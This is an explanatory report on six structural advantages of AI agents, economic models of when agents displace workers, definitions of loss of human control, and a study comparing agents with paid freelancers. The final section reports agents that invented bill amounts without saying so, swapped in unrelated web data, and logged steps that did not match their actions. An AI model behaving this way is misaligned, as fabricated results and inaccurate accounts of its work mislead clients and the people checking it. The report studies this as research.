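# Which structural advantages of AI agents displace workers and which endanger human control

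## Six advantages of AI agents and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction between steps. Companies already use agents to answer customers, process documents and write program code. The debate about agents is mainly about whether they will take over paid work that people now do, and whether people will keep the ability to direct and stop them. Agents have some advantages over human workers simply because they are software, though the debate tends to focus on how intelligent the models are. An agent can run at night, in two hundred copies, with direct access to a company's database, even if its judgement is no better than a junior clerk's. This section distinguishes six of these structural advantages: speed, parallelism, copyability, recall, tirelessness and tool access.

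### How an agent works

At the centre of an agent sits a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Engineers build a scaffold around it, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. Take an agent whose job is to find out why a month's invoices do not match the bank statement. The scaffold sends the model the request, along with a description of the tools on offer. The model produces a line of text that names a tool, say a command to open the invoice file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, call the three steps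 plan, act and observe, and do not count a system without this loop as an agent. (They reserve the word "harness" for the part of the software that runs the loop.)

*Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, calls the model "stateless", meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. At each step, the surrounding software must put whatever the model needs back into a prompt of limited length. So skill comes from the model, while memory, tools and the ability to keep going come from the software and hardware around it. An operator can therefore switch off most of the structural advantages without changing the model.

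### The six advantages

| Advantage | What it is | Unit | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly one agent finishes a task compared with one person | Elapsed minutes per task | An agent summarises a long lease in two minutes; a paralegal needs an afternoon |
| Parallelism | Many agents working at the same moment, on one job or on many | Agents running at once | Two hundred agents each read one supplier contract before lunch |
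| Copyability | Duplication of a trained worker's whole skill at almost no cost, so that supply grows without training anyone | Cost and delay of adding one more equally skilled worker | A firm with one good bookkeeping agent starts a second within a minute |
| Recall | Exact retention and retrieval of information | Share of stored items that come back correct | An agent quotes a warranty clause from a 2019 email word for word |
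| Tirelessness | The ability to work at any hour and for long stretches without fatigue, boredom or rest | Hours worked per week; errors late in a run against errors early on | A help desk answers at three in the morning on a public holiday |
| Tool access | Direct use of programs, data and accounts through code or a computer screen | Systems within reach, and permitted actions in each | An agent issues a refund itself instead of drafting a note to the accounts team |

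*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) listed these advantages of a mind running on a computer over a human one when no such mind existed. It classed serial speed, parallel power and memory as hardware advantages, freedom from boredom and fatigue as a benefit of editable motivation, and copying as an aid to co-operation. Sotala's concern was safety, because a population of digital minds might have goals unlike ours and more power to achieve them. The paper also covered labour, citing Robin Hanson's estimate that copyable workers could rapidly come to dominate major parts of the economy, since employers could copy whichever mind accepted the lowest wage until demand was met.

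Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a longer list. The passage from it in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* lists ten advantages, including speed, storage, freedom from fatigue, duplicability and shared memory. Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice. Speed and collective size are structural advantages, while quality is cleverness itself and falls outside the six. Bostrom's speed figures compare components rather than finished work. Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second and a processor runs at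 roughly two billion, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. The gap on finished tasks is far smaller. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents took 88.6% less time than people, which makes them about nine times as fast.

By 2025 the list had entered everyday arguments about jobs. In *Where AI Provides Value*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI may replace people wherever it has an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it does the work less well. Their "scale" combines parallelism and copyability, since it means doing in millions of places what a person does in one. Scope (passable work on any subject) and sophistication (weighing more factors than a person can) describe what a model can do, so they belong with quality. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on copying than on intelligence, though he gives only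 25% odds that the picture is roughly right.

Sotala, Bostrom's list of ten, and Schneier and Sanders have no separate entry for tool access. The earlier writers probably assumed that a mind inside a computer could operate other software. But a language model only produces text, so someone has to connect it to other software.

### Pairs that are easy to confuse

Speed and parallelism both shorten a job, so total completion time doesn't show which one is responsible. They differ when the work can't be divided. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact online, where a person running at ten times normal speed takes a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel are only slightly faster than one. Sotala gives the general rule, Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* workers finish it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one. When nine-tenths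 of the job is divisible, a hundred agents are about nine times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than ten times as fast. When the job is writing separate letters to five hundred customers, *f* is practically 1, so the speedup is nearly proportional to the number of agents.

The same arithmetic applies to a fast agent with slow tools. Suppose a programming task takes an hour, with twenty minutes for the model to produce its text and forty for the test software to run. A model ten times as fast cuts the total only to forty-two minutes. Words per second is therefore a poor measure of speed, and any measurement has to include the time the agent spends waiting for a slow website or a manager's approval.

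Parallelism and copyability are harder to separate, because agents usually have both. A law firm with forty lawyers has parallelism but not copyability, since it cannot copy its best lawyer and a forty-first takes years to train. Sotala puts the wait for a productive human at close to two or even three decades, and compares the cost of raising a child in the United States, $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, with the price of hardware for a digital copy. This comparison slightly favours the machine because it leaves out the cost of developing the first one. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, includes both a large fixed cost of development and a low cost for each replica. Sotala also uses the distinction to answer the view that machine minds would add nothing new in kind because corporations and governments are already more powerful than any individual. An organisation that hires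 more people gains parallel power, but no serial speed and nothing like copying. A clinic that can afford the hardware for only one agent has copyability without parallelism.

Copying an AI agent reproduces both its program and its memory state perfectly, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, so a new copy can begin with everything the old one had accumulated. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) adds that a firm can duplicate an improvement across all its agents. Defects spread the same way. If one copy misreads a date format, they all do, and many agents then fail at once for the same reason. A human team whose members have had different educations is less prone to this kind of correlated failure.

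Weekly output figures can make tirelessness look like speed. An agent that works at a person's pace around the clock puts in 168 hours a week, more than four times the standard 40. Tirelessness combines availability at any hour with stamina over a long run. Availability is easy to secure, but stamina is less certain, even though models don't get tired as people do. Reid and colleagues list losing track of the task over longer contexts as one way language models are unreliable.

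Tool access also has two parts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances, which are a system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, from permissions, which are the authorisations to use them. An agent may be able to reach a payments system but have permission only to read it. A human colleague often has the same accounts, and the agent's advantage is then that it can use them through code instead of by hand.

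### Why recall is not perfect

People sometimes credit AI with perfect recall. An agent's information sits in three different stores, and the description fits none of them completely.

The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as a process in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples and gradually learns abstract features and the relations between them. The weights end up as a lossy summary of those examples, so a model may reproduce a famous poem exactly but invent the date of an obscure court case.

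The context window is the text the model can read at a given step. It preserves that text word for word, but it has a fixed limit, and the agent has to reconstruct whatever the scaffold leaves out. Models also sometimes overlook text that is in the window.

External files are databases, notes and logs outside the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides them into short-term stores that last for one session and long-term stores that persist. External files store information exactly and can be enormous, but the agent has to retrieve the right item and fit it in the context window.

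If a customer gave a new delivery address in March, the agent's weights don't contain it, and the context window contains it only if the scaffold has loaded the March conversation. The customer file stores the address permanently, but the parcel goes to the right house only if the agent opens the file. Bostrom's case for machine memory rests on capacity. People keep four or five chunks in working memory, and on one estimate the adult brain stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap smartphone. This argument covers storage but not retrieval. An office worker can also search external files, so much of the agent's advantage over that worker is its speed in reading the results.

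### Price and quality

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists low cost, speed and replicability as key differences between agents and people, and Zeytoon-Nejad lists low cost with tireless operation and instant replication. It is better to treat low cost as a result of the other advantages than as a seventh. Copying adds supply without further training costs. Speed reduces the machine time per task, tirelessness spreads the cost of hardware over 168 hours a week instead of 40, and tool access saves the labour of moving work between programs. A separate entry for cost would count these advantages twice and bring in factors unrelated to the structure of agents, such as a chip shortage or a supplier's market power.

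The cost per accepted task is the figure that matters to a buyer. It is the full cost of getting one result the buyer will accept, including failed attempts, checking and repair. In the simplest case, the buyer checks every attempt and discards the failures. If an attempt costs *a*, a check costs *c*, and a share *p* of attempts passes, each accepted result costs (*a* + *c*)/*p*. With a $1 attempt and a $4 check, an accepted result costs $6.25 when 80% of attempts pass and $25 when 20% do.

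Quality is a separate condition, which enters through *p*. Schneier and Sanders write that accuracy "isn't the differentiator", because AI can win by being merely good and fast. This holds once enough of the work passes. Below that point, failed attempts and checks cancel the saving, unless checking is cheap and automatic. With software tests, for example, an operator can run twenty attempts in parallel and keep one that passes, so the number of attempts makes up for some of the missing quality.

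### Displacement and loss of control

Displacement is a fall in demand for human work in a task or occupation because agents do that work. Agents displace nobody when they do work that no person would have been hired to do. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, for example, predicts a market in "micro-tasks", such as writing one small program, for which a freelancer would need too much briefing to be worth hiring.

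Loss of control is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. Writers disagree on how bad or lasting it must be, and Stix and colleagues found no consensus when they reviewed the definitions. Some definitions require that control be gone with little hope of recovery, while the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does not necessarily imply that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the stricter condition, "no clear path to regaining control", but defines the causes broadly, including people passively ceding control as well as AI systems undermining it.

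Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. Deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The wide definition includes the recoverable cases, which is useful because the Singapore document reports evidence about particular capabilities but none that current systems can cause full loss of control.

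### The removal test

Most studies compare a whole agent with a whole person. When the agent wins, the result does not show which advantage mattered, because the agent is fast, copied, tireless and connected all at once. We can separate these advantages by imagining the agent without just one of them and asking whether the buyer would then choose the person. If so, that advantage is decisive. Schneier and Sanders give similar advice when they tell readers to look for the bottleneck in a process.

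Suppose it is six in the evening and an online shop needs 500 product pages live in German by eight the next morning. An agency with thirty translators in several time zones can meet the deadline for $10,000. At 45 minutes a page, the job takes 375 hours of work, or twelve and a half hours for the team. The shop can also run fifty copies of a translation agent, each taking one minute a page, for a total of $500 including checks. Assume the quality is acceptable either way. The shop picks the agents because they finish in ten minutes at a twentieth of the price.

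If each agent took a human 45 minutes a page, fifty copies would still finish in seven and a half hours, and they would be far cheaper than the agency even if the longer run doubled the bill. Speed is therefore not decisive. A single agent at full speed would have the work ready at 2:20 a.m., so parallelism is not decisive either. But a single slow agent would need more than two weeks, and the agency would get the order. Either advantage can make up for the loss of the other, so a test that removes only one at a time will miss their combined effect. The test has to remove pairs as well.

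Tirelessness combines stamina with availability at night, and only the availability is decisive here. The job takes ten minutes, so an eight-hour limit on shifts would change nothing, but an agent that kept office hours would start at nine, an hour after the deadline. Recall hardly matters, because a glossary of product names, which human translators also use, fits in the context window with each page. Without tool access, someone would have to paste the pages in and out of the shop's system, which would take nearly seventeen hours at two minutes a page. Two employees could do that overnight for a few hundred dollars, and the agents would keep the order, but they would lose it if nobody could stay.

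Copyability can determine how much human work agents displace across the market even when it doesn't change one shop's purchase. If the fifty agents kept running but nobody could make another, demand from other shops tonight would let their owner charge just under the agency's $10,000, and this shop would still choose the agents. But fifty agents can translate only 42,000 pages before eight o'clock, enough for 84 shops of this size, so the 85th would go back to human translators. The deadline matters too. With a month to spare, the price difference would decide the order instead of the agents' ability to work overnight.

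The test for loss of control is whether people could again direct, correct or stop the system if an advantage were removed, not whether a buyer would choose differently. In the translation job, the agents publish straight to the live site, so a mistranslated safety warning could be on all 500 pages by ten past six, before anyone has read one. Slower agents would help only if someone stayed up to read the pages. The shop could restore the check by withdrawing the agents' permission to publish and having one employee release the pages after looking at the warnings. This would cost a night's wages, and the agents would still be much the cheaper choice.

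## What economic theory says about when agents replace people

The shop in the translation job could easily afford to have an employee check the agents' work, because the agency charged twenty times as much. Where the price gap is narrower and agents fail more often, the cost of checking can decide who gets the work. Economists have modeled that choice and what happens to wages when firms across an economy make it. They disagree about which advantage of agents matters most, largely because they assume different things about checking, computing power and the tasks that agents can't do.

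### The adoption rule

The cost per accepted task was (*a* + *c*)/*p* for a buyer who discards failures and tries again. Suppose instead that a person redoes every failed attempt at the usual human price, *H*. The buyer pays for the attempt (*a*) and the check (*c*) every time, and pays *H* as well in the share 1 − *p* of cases that fail. The expected cost is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

The agent pays when this is less than *H*, which simplifies to the adoption rule:

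*a* + *c* < *pH*.

For an agent to replace a person, the cost of running it (*a*) plus the cost of checking its work (*c*) must be less than its success rate (*p*) times the price of human work (*H*). Dividing both sides by *p* gives (*a* + *c*)/*p* < *H*, so the same condition applies to a buyer who keeps retrying, provided each attempt has the same chance of passing. Copies of one model may well fail repeatedly on the same hard task, in which case it is better to call in a person early.

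The prices come from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, where professionals charged $24.79 on average and one of the agents cost $2.39 to run. The success rates in the table are illustrative. The middle column follows the rule as stated, and the last column assumes that a failed draft still saves the person half the work.

| Success rate | Most a check may cost if failures are worthless | Most a check may cost if a failed draft saves half the work |
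|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.09 | $11.24 |
| 16% | $1.58 | $11.99 |
| 50% | about $10.00 | $16.20 |
| 90% | $19.92 | $21.16 |

If the checker earns $40 an hour, $10.00 pays for fifteen minutes of checking and $1.58 pays for a little over two. Two minutes might be enough to see that a spreadsheet opens and its totals agree, but hardly enough to find a wrong assumption in it. The last column shows that with a weak agent that succeeds 16% of the time, a buyer who can salvage half of each failure can afford more than seven times as much checking.

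*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, applies the same formula. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's draft, at a cost of $86. A draft from GPT-4o cost about seven cents, but only 12.5% of its drafts beat the expert's own work, so using the model raises the average cost per task to about $402. GPT-5, whose drafts won 39% of the time, lowers it to about $307. (A draft can lose the comparison and still be usable, so these win rates probably understate *p*.) With an $86 review, an agent must succeed about 24% of the time to pay for itself, and if it were free to run, that threshold would fall by only a fifth of a percentage point. Even an agent that never failed would cost about a quarter as much as the expert, because the buyer would still have to pay for the review.

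The calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing human work, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. If the work the professional does for $24.79 needs the same check as the agent's, the most a check can cost while the agent still saves money doubles to about $20 at a 50% success rate, but rises only to $1.88 at 16%.

The rule also assumes that checks catch every failure. Suppose mistakes slip through in 2% more of an agent's tasks than of a professional's, and each costs $500 to fix. That adds $10 to the average cost of a task, which uses up the whole checking budget at 50% success. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long it makes sense to check a draft. In the main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it means ten hours lost. The best checking time is then about twelve minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error,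 under a minute when 1% do, and zero below about 0.85%. But a buyer has to know that the error rate is that low, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 352 consecutive checked drafts without an error.

A second agent could do the checking at lower cost. Lijo tested AI reviewers on short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. Reviewers who knew the true rate let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, most reviewers looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewers could find the errors, but how much they checked depended on an error rate that someone else had to measure.

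### The slow part of the job

Amdahl's law also covers jobs in which people do the slow part. If agents do a fraction *f* of a job *k* times as fast as a person, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. Agents were about 8.5 times as fast as people on the tasks that both completed in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* If half of a job speeds up by that much, its duration falls to 0.5 + 0.5/8.5, or 0.56 of the original, and the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 2. To make the job five times as fast, agents working at 8.5 times human speed would have to take over about 91% of it.

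Checking is often one of the slow steps. Lijo applies the limit to the GDPval figures, where GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes. With a 109-minute review, the work can go at most 3.6 times as fast as an unaided expert, and only 1.12 times as fast if the expert redoes every draft that loses the comparison. OpenAI had announced a speedup of roughly 100 times, counting only the models' own time. The upper limit of 3.6 would fall to 2.6 if GPT-5 were ten times slower and rise to 6.8 if reviewers needed half the time.

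An agent's speed affects employment less than it affects delivery times. Suppose an agent works at a clerk's pace and takes over half the work on each insurance file. If the steps must be done in sequence, each file takes as long as before, but the clerk spends half as many hours on it. The office then needs half the clerk hours, unless lower prices bring in more files. People keep doing the bottleneck tasks that agents cannot do, but they keep their hours only if demand for the finished product grows enough.

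Economists have built the same limit into models of growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy's output as a combination of tasks that are "weak links", meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The parameter that measures this is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they set below one. With two equally important tasks, output is

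*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = ½ this reduces to 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). If each task starts at 1 and agents raise the first to 8.5, total output rises from 0.5 to about 0.89, again a factor of 1.8. Output can't exceed *Y*₂, however large *Y*₁ becomes.

Firms in the model give a task to machines once machines do it more cheaply per unit. The two costs are equal at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year in the American data. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the American private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023. The estimate is rough because they identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research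 tool, a step they call "heroic".

Their projections depend heavily on how quickly machines take over the last human tasks. If automation continues its historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies about growth to the weak-link assumption. The slower projection extrapolates from seven decades in which machines almost never did the planning and judging that connected their tasks. Agents are an attempt to automate that work, so past data may be a poor guide to how long these weak links will last.

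Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but their users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, partly because a person still has to choose the problem. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) sees the essay as strong reason to expect only modest effects on growth for a decade or two. Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its risks sooner, because production needs every link to work, while someone who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one. An attacker's agent also doesn't have to wait for a reviewer, so it can work at full speed.

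### Knowledge without a time limit

The adoption rule describes one buyer facing a given price for an agent. Copyability matters when many buyers want the same skill. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) starts from the fact that much professional knowledge is tacit. An experienced claims assessor can't write down everything they know, so an employer can use the rest only during the assessor's working hours.

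Firms use fewer of those hours by forming hierarchies. In the model, each person has one unit of time and a knowledge level between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people handle routine cases and pass the ones they can't solve to experts. A worker with knowledge 0.6 passes on 40% of cases. If each question takes an expert half as long as a case takes the worker, one expert can support five such workers.

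Ide and Talamàs model AI as a technology that turns each unit of computing power into an agent with the same fixed level of knowledge, so all available computing power can use that knowledge at once. Each agent is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge. They assume there is so much computing power that some agents work without a human partner. If an agent can solve 42.5% of problems, it produces 0.425 units of output on average when working alone, and competition sets its rent at that amount. The wage of a person with the same knowledge therefore also becomes 0.425.

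Before AI, that person would have earned more by working under an expert. With the values that Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations, that wage was about 0.58, so AI lowers it by roughly a quarter. The most knowledgeable person's wage rises from about 1.58 to 2, because cheap agents now bring them more problems that only an expert can solve. A better agent, one that solves 85% of problems, also raises the wage of someone who can solve nothing alone, from about 0.36 to 0.425, because expert advice becomes cheap.

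These effects nearly vanish if agents can't be copied. If the inventor of the 42.5% agent could run only one, it would do one worker's job and wages across the economy would hardly change. Displacement comes from the number of copies, and which people lose depends on how good the agents are.

Whether agents can act autonomously also affects which workers lose. When agents may only advise, the least knowledgeable workers tend to gain most, and total output is lower than with autonomous agents. *Introducing AI Agents*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Talamàs, gives the intuition that advice is most useful to people who often get stuck. A rule limiting agents to advice would keep a person on every task, which might also help with control, but it would reduce output.

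Nobody becomes unemployed in the main model, because it contains more opportunities for work than people and agents together can take up. In an extension, Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power exceeds those opportunities, and everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job. The model also leaves out wrong answers that look right. A worker who can't solve a problem asks for help or produces nothing, so checking takes no time. Real agents do give wrong answers. Patwardhan and colleagues found that every AI model they tested sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Someone with limited hours has to check for these errors, which brings back some of the limit on working time that copying agents had removed.

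### Wages and the price of computing

Suppose an insurer pays claims handlers $30 an hour, and the computing needed for an AI agent to do the same work rents for $6. Because the agent can be copied, other insurers can also switch to it, until handlers accept about $6 an hour or the extra demand raises the price of computing. Economists would call the supply of this AI labor elastic, meaning that a small rise in price brings a large rise in quantity, whereas the supply of human experts is inelastic in the short run.

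Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a future with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with computing. In the long run, a wage can't exceed the value of the computing needed to replicate the worker's most computing-intensive task. Wages stay above zero because computing is scarce and a person who does the work frees computing for other uses. But output keeps growing with the stock of computing while wages stay under that limit, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Restrepo says related work by Anton Korinek and collaborators also focuses on the transition to general AI.

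Some tasks may remain human because growth doesn't depend on them. Restrepo suggests hospitality and the arts as examples. The same ceiling on wages limits this protection, since employers would automate the work if wages rose above the cost of the computing that could replace it.

How abruptly wages fall depends on whether computing power or know-how is scarcer. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually as it becomes cheaper, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful, each new capability spreads at once, and people with that skill can suddenly lose the extra pay its scarcity earned them. Restrepo puts all the world's computing at about 10²¹ operations a second, from an estimate for early 2023, and one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's computing equalled only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which would make it very scarce. But an agent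 doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a job, as the $2.39 price shows. Scarcity therefore depends on how much computing the particular task needs, which better algorithms can reduce without new chips.

### When comparative advantage protects wages

The standard reply to fears of replacement is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. An Econlib essay illustrates it with a master weaver who was better than his apprentice at everything, including winding bobbins. The apprentice still did the winding, because an hour of the master's time was worth more at the loom. People could likewise keep work that AI does better, as long as computing power has more valuable uses.

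Suppose an hour of computing can read 20 medical scans or write 10 letters to patients, and a person can read one scan or write five letters in an hour. In the time it takes to write a letter, the computer could read two scans but the person could read only a fifth of one, so the person should write the letters. If clinics pay $5 a scan and computing is scarce, an hour of it earns $100 reading scans. Its owner won't use it to write letters for less than $10 each, so the person can earn up to $50 an hour writing them.

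If data centres then expand until an hour of computing costs $1, a machine-written letter costs ten cents, and the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour writing letters. The person's comparative advantage in letters is as large as before, but it no longer supports a living wage. The principle of comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not how much the work will pay.

The Econlib essay accepts that cheap computing lets wages fall further, but expects physical limits and rising demand to keep computing scarce. It estimates that chips could become at most about 140 times denser. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, and most of that fall must have come from other improvements, because chips don't become 280 times denser in two years. A limit on density may not stop those improvements. Rising demand is the better argument,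 but it keeps wages up only if new uses for computing appear faster than computing capacity grows.

Restrepo also challenges the idea that people and machines would each specialise. If only people did a task that growth depends on, the task's output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until firms used computing for it too. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading his model as a formal version of the hope that even a superintelligence would have better things to do than human work. In the model, human work keeps some value, but an ever smaller share of the total.

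Restrepo proves that total wages, at least, can't fall below their level before general AI. A representative group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what it did before. If its members earned less than that outside the zone, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they can't be earning less.

This protection covers only the sum of wages, so claims handlers can lose while nurses gain. It also holds only if labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needs land and electricity that data centres also use, its workers can't recreate their old living standard, and total wages can fall. Restrepo thinks the scope for this is limited because AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. He shows that wages and the returns to such resources would still rise when added together, but this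 does little for a worker who owns no land.

### The cost of using markets

Companies employ people partly because buying the same work on the market takes effort. Someone has to find suppliers, compare prices, negotiate a contract and check that the work is delivered. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these transaction costs explain why firms exist. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could do many of these tasks at very low cost.

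Suppose a company pays an in-house designer $5,000 a month. A freelancer would do the same work for $4,200, but finding and supervising one takes $1,200 of a manager's time, so the company keeps its designer. If agents cut that overhead to $200, the freelancer becomes cheaper. The designer loses the job, but a person still does the design, and only the manager's searching and supervising disappears. By this argument, the workers most at risk are go-betweens such as brokers, recruiters and estate agents.

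The relevant advantages here are that agents can do many tasks in parallel and don't tire. A person looking for a contractor might call three, while an agent can ask hundreds for quotes at once and then monitor the job for months. Shahidi and colleagues add that people will accept decisions that are no better than their own, or even worse, if the agent saves them enough effort. Many of the agents' searches would be work nobody did before, so they would displace no one.

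Some of the gain cancels out when everyone has an agent. Shahidi and colleagues report that applying for a job now takes so little effort that many firms receive several times as many applications as in earlier years. Each applicant gains from parallelism, but employers have more applications to read. The argument also depends on agents knowing what their clients want and acting on it, because a buyer who has to supervise an agent as closely as they would a contractor saves nothing by using one.

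It is also unclear whether firms would shrink. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents could also lower the cost of coordination inside a company, since they exchange information almost instantly and designers can in principle build them not to shirk. Companies might then grow and bring more work in-house, with agents doing the work managers and supervisors do now.

### Which advantage displaces workers in each model

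| Model | Advantage that displaces workers | Assumption that carries the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rule | Any that lowers the running cost, once enough attempts pass | Failed attempts are worthless and checks catch every one |
| Bottlenecks and weak links | Speed has little effect while people do the slow tasks | Some tasks stay human, and others can't make up for them |
| Ide and Talamàs | Copyability, with autonomy affecting who loses | Computing is abundant and agents know when they are stuck |
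| Restrepo | Copyability, through the price of computing | Software can do all work, and computing keeps growing |
| Comparative advantage | None, while computing stays scarce | Computing has more valuable uses than the work people do |
| Transaction costs | Parallelism and tirelessness, mainly against go-betweens | Agents know and follow their clients' wishes |

Copyability has the strongest claim to displacing workers, because it makes an agent that is cheaper for one buyer available to every buyer, which caps everyone's wage. But both models that support this claim treat checking as free. If a person must review every result, adding agents does not increase the supply of reviewed work once reviewers are fully occupied. At the GDPval review time of 109 minutes, one expert can approve about four drafts in an eight-hour day, compared with finishing about one task unaided. So even if every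 draft passed, copying could remove at most 73% of the expert hours per task until reviews became faster or buyers stopped asking for them.

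## Agents and paid professionals on the same jobs

The 73% ceiling assumed that every draft passes. Several research groups have tested how many do by giving agents jobs that professionals were also paid to do, and some have timed and priced the attempts. The agents of 2025 were many times faster and cheaper than people on short tasks, but clients would have refused nearly all of their work on complete freelance projects. By mid-2026, the best agent's work was good enough on about one in six such projects.

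### Forty-eight freelancers and four agents

The prices in the adoption rule came from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, an October 2025 study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records, predicting share prices and designing a company's landing page. These skills feature in 287 American occupations that rely on computers. For each task the researchers hired three freelancers through Upwork, 48 in all, after reviewing their portfolios and client ratings. A tool logged every mouse and keyboard action along with a screenshot. The freelancers could use any software, including AI.

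Four agent set-ups did all 16 tasks. Two were ChatGPT Agent and Manus, commercial products from 2025. The other two used OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, once with GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and once with Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). These models are old by late-2026 standards, and the findings about the quality of their work are more out of date than the findings about how they work.

On tasks that both a person and an agent completed, agents took 88.3% less time. OpenHands cost 90.4% less than the professionals when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and 96.2% less, or $0.94 per task, when it ran on GPT-4o. The researchers did not estimate costs for the two commercial products, and none of these figures includes the time a person would spend checking the result.

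Much of the agents' speed seems to come from tool access. People and agents went through mostly the same steps in the same order, but the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even slides and logos, which people make by eye using menus and a canvas. Human recordings contained 981 actions on average, and agent recordings contained 34. On tasks that both completed, agents needed 11.7% of the time and 3.6% of the actions, so each agent action took about three times as long as a human one. Part of the difference in action counts comes from how actions were recorded, because an agent can write a whole file in one action while a person's typing is recorded phrase by phrase. Even so, the agents apparently saved time by replacing long series of clicks with a single program. The study doesn't show how fast they would have been with only a mouse, since all of them were free to write code.

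The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', based on programs that checked the results at several points in each task. One task was to copy amounts from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, which people found trivial. An agent that couldn't read the pictures made up plausible amounts and delivered the spreadsheet. It didn't mention making them up, even in its own reasoning. Another agent couldn't extract figures from the annual reports it had received, so it searched the web for other reports and used those. The researchers suspect that training rewards agents for producing an output, regardless of its content.

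Fabrication makes the work laborious to check, because a reviewer can find invented amounts only by going back to the bills, which is most of the original job. The agents' records don't help much, because the induced steps often just repeated the instruction ("extract data from the receipts") while the agent was doing something else.

People also did useful things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three freelancers on the landing-page task made a page that worked on phones and tablets, while every agent's page fitted only a laptop. A checker who went strictly by the brief would have missed this difference, but a client would notice it once someone opened the page on a phone.

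About a quarter of the freelancers used AI tools themselves. Most of them used AI for a single step, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, and worked 24.3% faster than colleagues without AI. The others handed over the entire task and were 17.7% slower, partly because reviewing and debugging the AI's work could take longer than doing the job by hand. A time-consuming check has the same effect in the adoption rule. These groups were small, with about nine of the 48 freelancers in the faster one and about three in the slower one. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and the researchers point out that people who delegate everything may know less about the task to begin with.

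The researchers then divided a job between a person and an agent. Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus finished the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. That is about three times as fast, compared with eight or nine times as fast when agents worked unaided on tasks they could do.

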